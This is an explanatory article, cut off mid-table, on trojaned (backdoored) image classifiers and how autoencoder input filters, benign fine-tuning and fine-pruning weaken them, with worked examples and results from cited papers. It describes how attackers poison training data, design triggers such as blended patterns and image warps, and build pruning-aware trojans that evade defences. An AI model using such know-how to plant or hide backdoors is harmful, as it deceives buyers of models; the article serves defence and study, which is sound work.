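# Defending trojaned classifiers with autoencoder input filters and benign fine-tuning

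## What is a trojaned classifier, and what can its buyer do?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. A trojaned classifier is a network whose weights also hold a hidden behaviour. It labels ordinary pictures as a sound model would, but when a picture carries a particular mark, called the trigger, it returns a label that an attacker picked in advance, called the target class. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses "trojan" and "backdoor" as synonyms for this hidden behaviour.

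Many users of neural networks are exposed to trojans because they do not train their own networks. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so people hire someone else to do it or download a finished model. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists three ways an attacker can insert a trojan: through training data that the user got from a third party, through an outside service that runs the training, and through a ready-made model. The buyer of a classifier faces the third. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), which proposed both of the defences discussed here, gives the example of a firm that buys a face recogniser for its doors from a vendor who has trained it to identify a spy as someone with legitimate access.

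### How a trojan gets into the weights

Attackers usually trojan a classifier by poisoning its training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images, changes their labels to the target class, mixes them with the untouched images and trains the network in the normal way. In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the triggered images are extra copies added to the training set. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a common variant in which each clean pair of image and label has a fixed probability of being replaced during training by a triggered image with the target label.

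Poisoning works because the trigger appears with the target label whatever else the picture shows. This makes the trigger a very reliable clue to the label, so training strengthens the weights that respond to it. Gu and colleagues found that their digit recogniser had developed first-layer filters that served only to detect the trigger. Their traffic-sign detector had three groups of units in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in view.

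A few poisoned images can be enough to trojan a classifier. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 images of people in a certain pair of purple sunglasses to a face dataset of about 600,000 pictures, and the trained classifier identified over 90% of later wearers as the target person. Their attacker could only add samples to someone else's data. A malicious vendor who runs the training can also alter its settings or set weights by hand, and a buyer has to consider this stronger attacker.

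For many triggers, one formula describes how the mark enters the image:

x' = (1 − m)x + mp

Here x is the clean image, p is the trigger's pattern and x' is the triggered image. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where m is 0, the pattern replaces it where m is 1, and values in between blend the two.

Suppose an image is a strip of four grey pixels, x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the pattern is white, only the last pixel changes, and the strip becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0). If the mask is instead 0.1 everywhere and the pattern is (1, 0, 1, 0), the first pixel becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and the whole strip becomes (0.28, 0.36, 0.64, 0.72). Every pixel changes, but none by more than 0.08. An attacker who wants to get past a human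 inspector keeps the mask small, covering either a few pixels or all of them faintly.

### Four kinds of trigger

The fixed patch is the oldest and simplest trigger, and is usually called BadNets. Gu and colleagues put a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of handwritten digit images, and a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on traffic signs.

A faint blend across the whole image uses the second calculation above, with the same small mask value at every pixel. Chen and colleagues blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon in some experiments and random noise in others.

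Image warping adds no pattern, so the blending formula does not describe it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth distortion as its trigger, the same one each time, as if the picture were printed on rubber and pulled gently in several places. People who inspected the images misjudged 28% of them, compared with less than 8% for each of four earlier kinds of trigger.

The Input-Aware attack gives every image its own trigger. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a second network to generate a pattern for each image, and they train the classifier to give the true label when an image carries a pattern made for a different one. The classifier did so for 88% to 97% of these mismatched pairs, depending on the dataset. A defender who recovered one trigger would therefore learn little about the rest.

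Attacks also differ in their target label. Most experiments use a single target class for all triggered images. In an "all-to-all" attack, the target depends on the true class, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5.

### Why a test on clean images finds nothing

A careful buyer will measure the model's accuracy on images the vendor has never seen and accept it only if the accuracy is high enough. A trojaned model passes this test because the images carry no trigger to set off the hidden behaviour, and because the poisoned training set still held plenty of correctly labelled examples to teach the network its proper task. Gu and colleagues trained trojaned digit recognisers for every pairing of a true digit with a false one. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an untrojaned network, and sometimes slightly below it. Do and colleagues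 report similar results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their untrojaned model classified 94.8% of clean images correctly, and five models with different trojans scored between 94.3% and 95.2%. Each of the five also assigned the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered images.

No number of extra clean images would help the buyer detect a trojan. The buyer also has no trusted copy of the model to compare answers with, and since every classifier makes some mistakes, a strange answer doesn't prove tampering. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) cites a 2022 proof that an attacker can plant backdoors that no one can detect without breaking standard cryptography.

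### Three measures on one hundred images

Suppose that a researcher has planted a trojan in a traffic-sign classifier, with "speed limit" as the target class, and has 100 clean test images, none of which shows a speed-limit sign. The classifier labels 95 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy is 95%. The researcher then adds the trigger to all 100, and the classifier calls 98 of them speed-limit signs, so the attack success rate is 98%. (Some papers use the terms Trojan activation rate or Trojan accuracy for this number.)

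The researcher then applies a defence and repeats both tests. The classifier now labels 92 of the clean images correctly, so the defence has lowered clean accuracy by three points. It labels 6 of the triggered images as speed-limit signs, gives 70 their true label, and gives 24 some other wrong label. The attack success rate has therefore fallen to 6%. The recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true label with the defence in place, is 70%.

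The last two figures need not add up to 100%. In the example, the classifier still misreads 30 of the 100 triggered signs, even though the defence looks excellent if judged by attack success alone. An attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign may not care what the car takes it for. For this reason, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava (2020), in *ConFoc*, insist on measuring accuracy on triggered inputs.

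The example left out speed-limit signs because they are the target class. With ten equally common classes, including them would make ten of the 100 images speed-limit signs, and a flawless classifier would score an "attack success" of 10% simply by labelling those correctly. Do and colleagues drop such images when they compute the rate for attacks with one target class. Even then the rate may not reach zero, because a sound model will sometimes mistake another sign for a speed-limit sign. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) therefore also reports clean accuracy and attack success for a never-poisoned counterpart of each trojaned model, using the same triggered images. Applying the same defence to this counterpart also separates the harm done by the defence from the harm done by the trojan.

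A real buyer can compute only the first of the three measures, because the other two require the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret. To estimate how often an attack would still succeed after applying a defence, the buyer has to rely on experiments in which researchers planted the trojans themselves.

### Hardening, detection and data cleaning

Both defences are forms of model hardening, in which the buyer changes the suspect model or its inputs without first deciding whether the model holds a trojan. Detection tries to decide exactly that, for example by searching for a small pattern that pushes every image towards one label. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, covers detection and mitigation in separate chapters. A third task is cleaning the training data, in which the defender looks for poisoned samples before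 or during training. A buyer who receives only the finished network cannot do this. Goldwasser and colleagues compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. They prove that it can succeed against undetectable backdoors, but their proof covers special constructions and relies on assumptions about the true labels (that they lie close to a linear function, for example), so it does not extend to autoencoders or fine-tuning. In practice, hardening can also lower accuracy on clean inputs, which harms the buyer of a trojan-free model without any benefit.

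### What the buyer has, and what it allows

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It has as many outputs as inputs, but a narrow layer in the middle keeps it from copying the picture directly, so it has to learn a compressed description of the kind of picture it trains on. When an autoencoder is used as an input filter, the classifier receives its reconstruction instead of the original picture.

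Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further, starting from its current weights instead of random ones. For each batch of examples, it compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Benign fine-tuning uses only clean examples.

The autoencoder's training compares each picture with its own reconstruction, so it needs clean images but no labels, and it treats the classifier as a black box that takes an image and returns an answer. Fine-tuning needs a correct label for every image, and weights that the buyer can both read and change. A buyer may not have these. The vendor may offer the model only as a remote service, or sell it as a chip with the weights fixed in the circuit, and the buyer may want the classifier precisely because nobody has labelled the images. Defences vary widely in what they require, and *SoK* (2025),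 a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, records for each defence what the defender knows, which data and parts of the model the defender can access, and what the defender can alter.

| Clean images | Access to the classifier | Autoencoder filter | Benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | No | No |
| Without labels | Outputs only | Yes | No |
| Without labels | Weights open to change | Yes | No, unless someone labels the images |
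| With labels | Outputs only | Yes | No |
| With labels | Weights readable but fixed | Yes | No |
| With labels | Weights open to change | Yes | Yes |

The table describes the plain autoencoder from 2017. Some later filters have additional requirements. For example, Do and colleagues train theirs partly on the classifier's errors, which requires labels and, with the usual training method, read access to the classifier's weights. The training doesn't change those weights.

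Fine-tuning is done once, before the model is deployed, and doesn't slow the classifier down. A filter has to process every input for as long as the classifier is in use, and it can protect the classifier only if the buyer controls how images reach it. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 20 attacks and 32 defences for comparison under equal conditions, classifies fine-tuning as a post-training defence. Under its scheme, a filter would count as an inference-stage defence.

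Either way, the buyer has to trust the clean images, which must not come from the attacker and should resemble the pictures the classifier will be given in use. The attacker must also have no part in the hardening. The buyer will usually have far fewer clean images than the vendor had. A buyer who had the whole original training set, knew it was clean, and had enough computing power could train a new classifier instead of hardening the suspect one.

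## How does an autoencoder in front of the classifier stop a trojan?

A buyer who cannot look inside a classifier can still control what goes into it. Liu and colleagues therefore filter the inputs, arguing that triggers tend to look different from the images a classifier normally receives. A digit reader normally receives handwritten digits, and a face recogniser at an office door mostly receives the faces of staff. The attacker has good reason to avoid triggers that resemble these inputs, because if ordinary images could set off the trojan, the classifier would be less accurate and the buyer's tests would turn up unexplained errors. An autoencoder that can only reproduce the kind of image found in clean data should therefore spoil the trigger.

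### Rebuilding each picture through a narrow layer

The autoencoder has three hidden layers between its input and output. It takes in a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 brightness values. The network compresses these into a shorter list of numbers at the middle layer, called the code, and then expands the code back into 784 values. The middle layer applies the logistic sigmoid, y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. All the other layers use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

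Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights w to make this error as small as possible:

E(w) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(w, xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Here n is the number of clean images, xᵢ is one of them, and f(w, xᵢ) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The double bars stand for the sum of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the reconstruction and the original. The formula averages this sum over all the images and halves it. Liu and colleagues give the same formula for training a classifier, except that the correct label replaces the last xᵢ.

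The formula doesn't include the classifier, so a buyer could train the filter before the classifier arrives and could put the same filter in front of another vendor's model for the same kind of picture. The drawback is that the filter isn't trained to prioritize the details the classifier needs. An error in the background counts as much as an error of the same size in the stroke that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

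The filter's success depends on how much information the middle layer lets through. Do and colleagues showed this by testing four designs of their own later filter on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One design had extra connections that carried the picture around the middle layer. It lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, but attack success stayed above 98% for all five trojans. The simplest design reduced attack success to between 3% and 15%, but lowered clean accuracy by 33 to 41 points. The layer has to be narrow enough to remove the trigger and wide enough to keep the subject of the picture. A buyer can check the second condition by measuring clean accuracy, but would need a copy of the trigger to check the first.

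### A filter for three pixels

A very small example makes it possible to calculate exactly what a filter keeps. Suppose that an image has three pixels, with brightness a, b and c. In every clean image that the buyer has collected for training, the first two pixels are equally bright and the third is black, so every training image has the form (t, t, 0). The autoencoder has a single unit in the middle and uses neither sigmoid nor ReLU, which makes it a linear autoencoder. One number is enough to describe a training image, and the autoencoder can use the average of the first two pixels. It writes this average into both of them and leaves the third pixel black:

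(a, b, c) → ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2, 0)

Every training image comes out unchanged, so the training error is zero. In general, the best linear autoencoder moves each input to the nearest point on the line (or plane, if the code has two numbers) along which the training data vary most. In the example, this is the line of images with a = b and c = 0. This general rule is an old theorem that Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) take as their starting point in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*.

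The table follows five inputs through the filter. The three triggered images all started as the clean image in the top row.

| Input | How it arose | Output of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0) | Clean image | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.4, 0.4, 1) | Trigger turns the third pixel white | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.4, 0) | Trigger adds 0.4 to the first pixel | (0.6, 0.6, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0) | Trigger adds 0.2 to each of the first two pixels | (0.6, 0.6, 0) |
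| (0.5, 0.3, 0) | Clean image slightly unlike any in the training set | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The white third pixel disappears. The classifier receives exactly the image the attacker started from, so the attack fails and the classifier can give the true label.

When the trigger brightens the first pixel, the filter leaves half of the added brightness there and moves the other half to the second pixel. If the trojan responds to a contrast between the first two pixels, the filter stops it, because the output has no such contrast. If the trojan responds to any first pixel brighter than 0.5, the output still activates it. The classifier doesn't receive the original image in either case, so it may give a wrong label even when the trojan isn't activated.

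The trigger that brightens both pixels equally passes through the filter unchanged, because (0.6, 0.6, 0) has the same form as the training images. Testing would reveal the trojan only if the buyer had genuine images with a brightness of 0.6, which would also set it off. If the brightness of the clean images always lies between 0.1 and 0.5, no clean test reaches 0.6, but the filter still lets the trigger through because averaging works equally well at any brightness.

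Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder with a narrow layer perfectly reproduces some inputs that lie arbitrarily far from all the training data. They found something similar in a non-linear autoencoder with a two-number code, trained on the handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s of MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. By searching through the possible codes, they produced an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any real digit in the training set was 8.47. The effect depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and Bouman and Heskes were studying the detection of odd inputs, not trojans. In their smaller experiments, sigmoid networks reproduced far-off inputs less readily than ReLU networks, so the sigmoid layer in the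 middle of the 2017 filter may give it some protection. An attacker could still look for a trigger that gets through the filter by training a similar autoencoder, since Liu and colleagues assume that both sides have the clean data.

The last row of the table is an image that no attacker has altered, (0.5, 0.3, 0). The buyer's training images happened to include none in which the first two pixels differ, so the filter averages those pixels and outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0), just as it averages away the attacker's contrast in (0.8, 0.4, 0). If the classifier needs the difference between those pixels to tell two classes apart, the filter causes a mistake.

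This kind of filter removes features that its clean training data lack, whether or not they belong to a trigger. It therefore removes some harmless detail and lets through triggers that fit the general form of those data. For example, a trigger that slightly warps a photograph of a face gets through because the result still looks like a photograph of a face.

Even the white third pixel disappears completely only if training sets one weight properly. Training corrects the weight on a pixel in proportion to the pixel's brightness, and the third pixel is black in every training image, so the weight that connects it to the middle unit never moves from its random starting value. If that value is 0.3, the filter turns (0.4, 0.4, 1) into (0.7, 0.7, 0), which removes the white pixel but brightens the other two. A common remedy is a small penalty for large weights, added to the training error. Kunin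 and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, a linear autoencoder's compressing weights end up equal to its rebuilding weights. The third pixel's rebuilding weight is zero, so its compressing weight becomes zero too, and the only side effect is a slightly dimmer output. Adding a little random noise to the clean images would also fix the problem. The problem may arise with real pictures too, because the corners of MNIST images are black and triggers are often placed in a corner.

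### Printed 4s among handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues tested their filter on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their classifier had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 300 units and one output for each digit. As triggers they used images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. A printed 4 resembles a handwritten one but comes from a different source and has its own regularities.

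Ten classifiers were trojaned by adding 864 printed 4s, all labelled as the target class, to the 60,000 handwritten digits in the training data. Each classifier had a different digit as its target class. An eleventh was trained on the handwritten digits alone. The trojans worked on 99.2% of 152 further printed 4s. On handwritten digits, the trojaned classifiers were on average only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the clean one.

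The researchers then trained the autoencoder on 60,000 clean images, the same number the vendor had used for the classifier, and placed it in front of all eleven models. It changed handwritten digits little but distorted the printed 4s, some so much that a person could no longer tell what digit they showed.

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, average of ten trojaned classifiers | 99.2% | 9.8% |
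| Clean accuracy, average of ten trojaned classifiers | 97.77% | 95.41% |
| Clean accuracy, never-poisoned classifier | 97.97% | 96.97% |

Liu and colleagues tested the filter on 1,016 printed 4s. This is the sum of 864 and 152, so the test set probably included the images used to plant the trojans. If so, that made the test harder for the filter, because a trojan should respond most reliably to the triggers it was trained on.

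According to the paper's summary, the filter disabled 90.2% of the triggers. The remaining 9.8% is about the success rate that chance alone would produce, so the filter did better than the 90.2% suggests. A classifier with no trojan gives each printed 4 some label, say 9, which counts as a successful attack when the target class is 9 and as a failure for each of the other nine targets. Averaged over all ten targets, its attack success rate is exactly 10%, whatever labels it gives.

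Another result in the paper supports the same conclusion. With the filter in place, the trojaned classifiers gave the same answer as the clean one on 96.8% of the printed 4s. They disagree with the clean classifier whenever a trojan forces an answer it would not have given, so the trojans can have changed at most 3.2% of the answers. Some of these disagreements must have other causes, since any two separately trained networks sometimes disagree.

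The filter's effect on clean accuracy is harder to interpret. On 10,000 test digits, the filter caused about 100 extra mistakes in the clean classifier and an average of 236 in the trojaned ones. The 100 come from blurring the digits. The other 136 could partly be chance, because the experiment had only one clean classifier for comparison. They could also come from the trojans. The trojaned networks had learned to distinguish pen strokes from print, and an autoencoder tends to smooth pen strokes, so a few rebuilt digits may have looked enough like print to trigger the hidden behaviour. If so, many of the extra mistakes should have been in the target class, but Liu and colleagues do not report which wrong labels the classifiers gave.

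### How much the test can show

The trigger in this experiment is a complete picture. In the blending formula, the mask would be 1 at every pixel, so nothing of an original image would remain. Most attackers instead add a mark to a picture that the classifier is supposed to recognize, such as a sticker on a stop sign, and the buyer wants the filter to remove the mark while keeping the sign legible. The experiment can't show whether the filter does this, and Liu and colleagues report no recovery accuracy. They could have counted how many printed 4s the classifiers labeled as 4s with the filter in place, but that would not measure agreement with the clean classifier, which may also misclassify a distorted 4.

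Some systems need a way to refuse an input, because agreement with a clean classifier isn't enough. In the paper's example of a face recogniser at a door, an autoencoder trained on staff faces would rebuild the spy's face as something closer to a staff member's. The classifier must still output a name from its list. If everyone on the list may enter, any name opens the door, even though the trojan has played no part.

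The paper also proposes anomaly detection, which does reject inputs. It trains ten yes-or-no classifiers on labelled clean images, one for each digit, and rejects any image that none of them accepts. When these classifiers were decision trees (chains of simple yes-or-no rules), the defence caught 99.8% of the printed 4s but also wrongly rejected 12.2% of the genuine handwritten digits.

The ten trojaned classifiers also vary little, because they have different target labels but share one design, one dataset and one set of triggers. They show that the result doesn't depend on which digit the attacker wants, but provide little evidence about other attacks. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who expected the filter and chose a trigger to get past it.

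MNIST is also an unusually easy dataset for an autoencoder. Its images are small, grey and centred on a plain black background, so a short code can describe most of what matters about a pen stroke. A photograph has texture, lighting and background, so a code short enough to lose a faint trigger may also lose what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When Do and colleagues retested the 2017 filter on harder datasets, its success depended heavily on the trigger, and about three in four attacks that used warped photographs of faces still succeeded.

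## How does further training on benign data weaken a trojan?

An input filter leaves the trojan in the classifier's weights, so any trigger that gets past the filter still works. Benign fine-tuning changes those weights. Liu and colleagues proposed it alongside the autoencoder and call it re-training.

### Re-training the digit classifiers

Each step of re-training adjusts all the vendor's weights together, by the same rule as ordinary training:

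w ← w − α∇E(w)

Here w is the vector of weights and E is the average error on the clean images. The gradient ∇E(w) gives the rate at which the error would grow if each weight increased, so subtracting it from the weights reduces the error. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and the buyer repeats the step until the weights barely change.

This rule doesn't refer to the trojan, because the buyer has no triggered images and so E contains none. Liu and colleagues claim only that re-training "may" overwrite the trojan. They hope to benefit from catastrophic forgetting, a well-known weakness of neural networks. A network that learns a second task often loses the first, because the second task needs the same weights. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) note that a new task causes forgetting when its inputs resemble the old ones but call for different answers. In *Rethinking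 Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also tie forgetting to the overlap between the two tasks, and warn that tuned models can keep remnants of the trojan.

Liu and colleagues retrained the eleven MNIST classifiers from their filter experiment on up to 12,000 clean digits, a fifth as many as in the original training set. Average attack success fell from 99.2% to 5.9% with 12,000 digits, and it dropped below 10% only with more than 10,000.

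The final figure of 5.9% is below the 10% expected by chance, so the average shows no sign of a working trojan. However, a single network could still have one. The average would be 5.9% if all ten networks gave the attacker's label to about 6% of the printed 4s, or if one network did so for 59% and the other nine never did. The second pattern is quite possible because one of the ten networks had 4 as its target class, and clean training does not penalize that network for labeling a printed 4 as a 4.

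The other trojans were probably easier to remove by re-training because printed 4s look like handwritten 4s. Re-training uses many handwritten 4s labelled 4, and each one also makes the network more likely to classify the printed digit correctly. A buyer who fine-tunes a traffic-sign classifier doesn't get this benefit against a trojan triggered by a yellow sticker, since no clean image contains anything like the sticker.

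Re-training also lowered clean accuracy from about 98% to about 96%. The never-poisoned classifier lost as much as the trojaned ones, so the loss came from the re-training and not from removing a trojan. Liu and colleagues suggest that the 12,000 digits were too few to represent handwritten digits well. This is plausible because a network with more than 238,000 weights can fit the peculiarities of a small sample. The loss isn't inevitable, since plain fine-tuning never lowered clean accuracy in the 2018 experiments described below.

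### Neurons that receive no correction

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call the MNIST test a toy example and give a reason why fine-tuning can fail on other networks. Most neurons in these networks use ReLU, so they output 0 whenever their weighted input is negative. In a face recogniser and a speech recogniser, they found neurons that respond only to the trigger, as Gu and colleagues had in their traffic-sign detector. On clean data such a neuron outputs 0, and a small change to its weights leaves the output at 0. The error on clean data therefore has zero gradient with respect to those weights, so it doesn't cause fine-tuning to change them.

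A single neuron is enough to follow the calculation. Suppose that the trigger is one white pixel in a corner that is black in every clean image, as in one of Gu and colleagues' attacks on MNIST. Let p be the brightness of this pixel. The trojan consists of one neuron,

h = ReLU(2p − 1),

and the network adds 10h to the score of the target class.

| Image | p | 2p − 1 | h | Added to the target score |
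|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Ten points are usually decisive. Classifiers commonly convert scores into probabilities so that each extra point multiplies the odds of a class against any other by about 2.7, and ten points multiply them by about 22,000.

The neuron has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 10. To find out how training would change them, let g be the rate at which the error grows with the target score, and let s be the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is silent. The gradients are then:

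- g × h for the outgoing weight
- g × 10 × s for the bias
- g × 10 × s × p for the incoming weight

On a clean image, h, s and p are all 0, so all three gradients are 0 whatever the value of g. Clean images therefore produce no correction here, even if the network gets them badly wrong or trains on more of them.

Weight decay, which is part of many training recipes, does affect silent neurons because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the outgoing weight by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995. At that rate, the weight takes ln 2 / 0.000005, or about 139,000 steps, to fall from 10 to 5. A buyer with 12,000 images in batches of 128 would have to go through all of them nearly 1,500 times. If decay also shrinks the incoming weight and the bias, h falls along with the outgoing weight, and the neuron's contribution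 to the score halves in about 69,000 steps. The remaining five points would still multiply the odds of the target class by almost 150.

Gu and colleagues had already tried an extreme version of this situation. They took a trojaned detector for American traffic signs, froze its convolutional layers, and trained new final layers on clean Swedish signs. The trigger neurons were in a frozen layer and still responded to the trigger. The new detector correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A detector built the same way from an untrojaned network correctly classified 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

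A trojan can also survive clean training without silent neurons. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use a standard approximation for small weight changes, in which the output for a triggered image changes by the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times the output's sensitivity to that weight. If the terms cancel out, the output stays the same, however much the network has learned about clean images. The weights have then moved at right angles to the direction that would disturb the trojan. A silent neuron's own weights add nothing to the sum because they don't move at all. Zhang and colleagues also prove that clean training can disturb the trojan more when its gradients overlap more with the trojan's.

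In one test, a network was trained for 10 passes on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with a simple BadNets patch, then for 100 passes on clean images alone. The network still had much to learn when the clean stage began, and its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%. Attack success was 100% both before and after the clean stage.

### Why fine-tuning often works anyway

The neuron in the example takes a pixel as direct input, but most neurons in a deep network take the outputs of earlier layers, and training on clean images does change those layers. Fine-tuning can therefore change what a trigger neuron receives even if it never changes the neuron's own weights. The trigger may also act through neurons that the network needs to classify clean images.

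Suppose that the trojan uses a shared neuron, h = ReLU(2p + q), where q is the brightness of some ordinary part of the picture. On a clean image with q = 0.5, the neuron outputs 0.5 and adds 5 points to the target score, which other weights in the trained network have to offset. The outgoing weight now has a gradient of g × 0.5. With the error measure that most classifiers use, g is the probability that the network wrongly gives to the target class. If this is 0.02 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step lowers the weight by 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001. At that pace it takes 50,000 steps to bring the weight from 10 down to 5. If the network were less sure of itself and gave the target class a probability of 0.5, 2,000 steps would be enough. (Images that really belong to the target class push the weight the other way.)

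Sharing neurons with the clean task exposes a trojan to correction, but the correction can be very small. A purchased classifier already labels most clean images correctly, so its error and gradients are small. *Selective Amnesia* describes this as the basic limit of fine-tuning, and Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier, trojaned with a faint blended image, for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data. Attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. Most neurons in the last convolutional layer barely changed, and gradients throughout that layer were small when fine-tuning began. Neurons closely linked to the trojan had gradients about as large as the rest, so in this network they were not protected by being inactive on clean images.

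A higher learning rate changes the weights more for the same gradients. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) found that trojans survived 100 passes through the data at a low learning rate, faded gradually at 0.001 and disappeared within one pass at 0.1, although the highest rate also reduced accuracy on clean data. Large weight changes disrupt both the trojan and normal classification, but training on clean data can restore only normal classification.

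Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, examined separately how far fine-tuning moves a classifier's weights and in which direction. They fine-tuned classifiers with four different trojans, using all the available clean data so that a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. For most of the trojans, fine-tuning lowered the clean error but left attack success high. They then tested weights along a straight line from the original weights through the fine-tuned ones, up to twice the distance between them. Beyond the fine-tuned point, attack success dropped sharply while the clean error hardly changed.

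Their explanation assumes that the vendor's training left the trojan at a local optimum, where any small change in the weights can only make it work less well or leave it as it was. Let L be the error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, so that a high L means a failing trojan. Near the original weights,

L(t) − L(0) ≈ (t²/2) dᵀHd

Here d is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, and t is the position along the line, with 0 at the original weights and 1 at the fine-tuned ones. The matrix H describes how steeply L curves upwards in each direction. Doubling t multiplies the damage to the trojan by four. But if L is flat in the direction d, dᵀHd is 0 and moving farther does no damage while the approximation holds. The silent neuron contributes nothing to dᵀHd, because without weight decay d is 0 for all its weights.

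Neither account fully predicts which trojans will fade. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 generally worked when the attacker had poisoned 10% or more of the training images, and usually failed at lower rates. Triggered and clean images produced clearly separate patterns in the network's last layers at the higher rates, but the patterns were tangled together at the lower ones. If separate neurons were the main obstacle, the result should have been the opposite, because a trojan mixed up with normal behaviour would be easier to remove.

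### Pruning before fine-tuning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg combined fine-tuning with pruning, which deletes neurons from a network. Engineers already used pruning to make networks smaller and faster, since many neurons contribute little. As a defence, it can delete the silent neurons that fine-tuning can't correct. The combined method, fine-pruning, has four steps:

1. Run clean images through the classifier and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A "neuron" here is a whole channel, which looks for the same feature everywhere in the picture.)
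2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Continue in order of increasing average until clean accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on labelled clean data.

In the one-pixel example, the silent neuron has an average output of 0, so pruning deletes it early and removes the whole ten-point bonus. The shared neuron has a higher average and may well survive, but fine-tuning can correct it.

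Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first tried pruning alone. The earliest deletions changed nothing because those neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Attack success fell sharply once they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. Further deletions started to remove neurons needed for the normal task. A buyer sees only clean accuracy and can't tell when the trojan is gone, so the method keeps deleting neurons until accuracy drops. With accuracy loss limited to four points, pruning reduced attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

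An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that triggered and clean inputs activate the same neurons. The neurons that stay silent on clean inputs then don't carry the trojan, so deleting them leaves it intact. Pruning alone was almost useless against this attack. On the face recogniser, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack began to fail. The fourth step of fine-pruning, further training on clean data, is meant for this case, because the neurons that carry the trojan now also receive gradients from clean inputs.

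The researchers tested the full method on three models:

- The face recogniser distinguished 1,283 people, and its trojan identified anyone in a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person.
- The speech recogniser identified spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it answer with the next digit up (0 after 9).
- The traffic-sign detector sorted signs into three groups, and a sticky note made it choose either of the two wrong ones.

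| Model and defence | Clean accuracy, ordinary attacker | Attack success, ordinary attacker | Clean accuracy, pruning-aware attacker | Attack success, pruning-aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, no defence | 97.8% | 100.0% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Faces, fine-tuning | 97.8% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Faces, fine-pruning | 97.8% | 0.0% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Speech, no defence | 99.0% | 77.0% | 98.8% | 78.0% |
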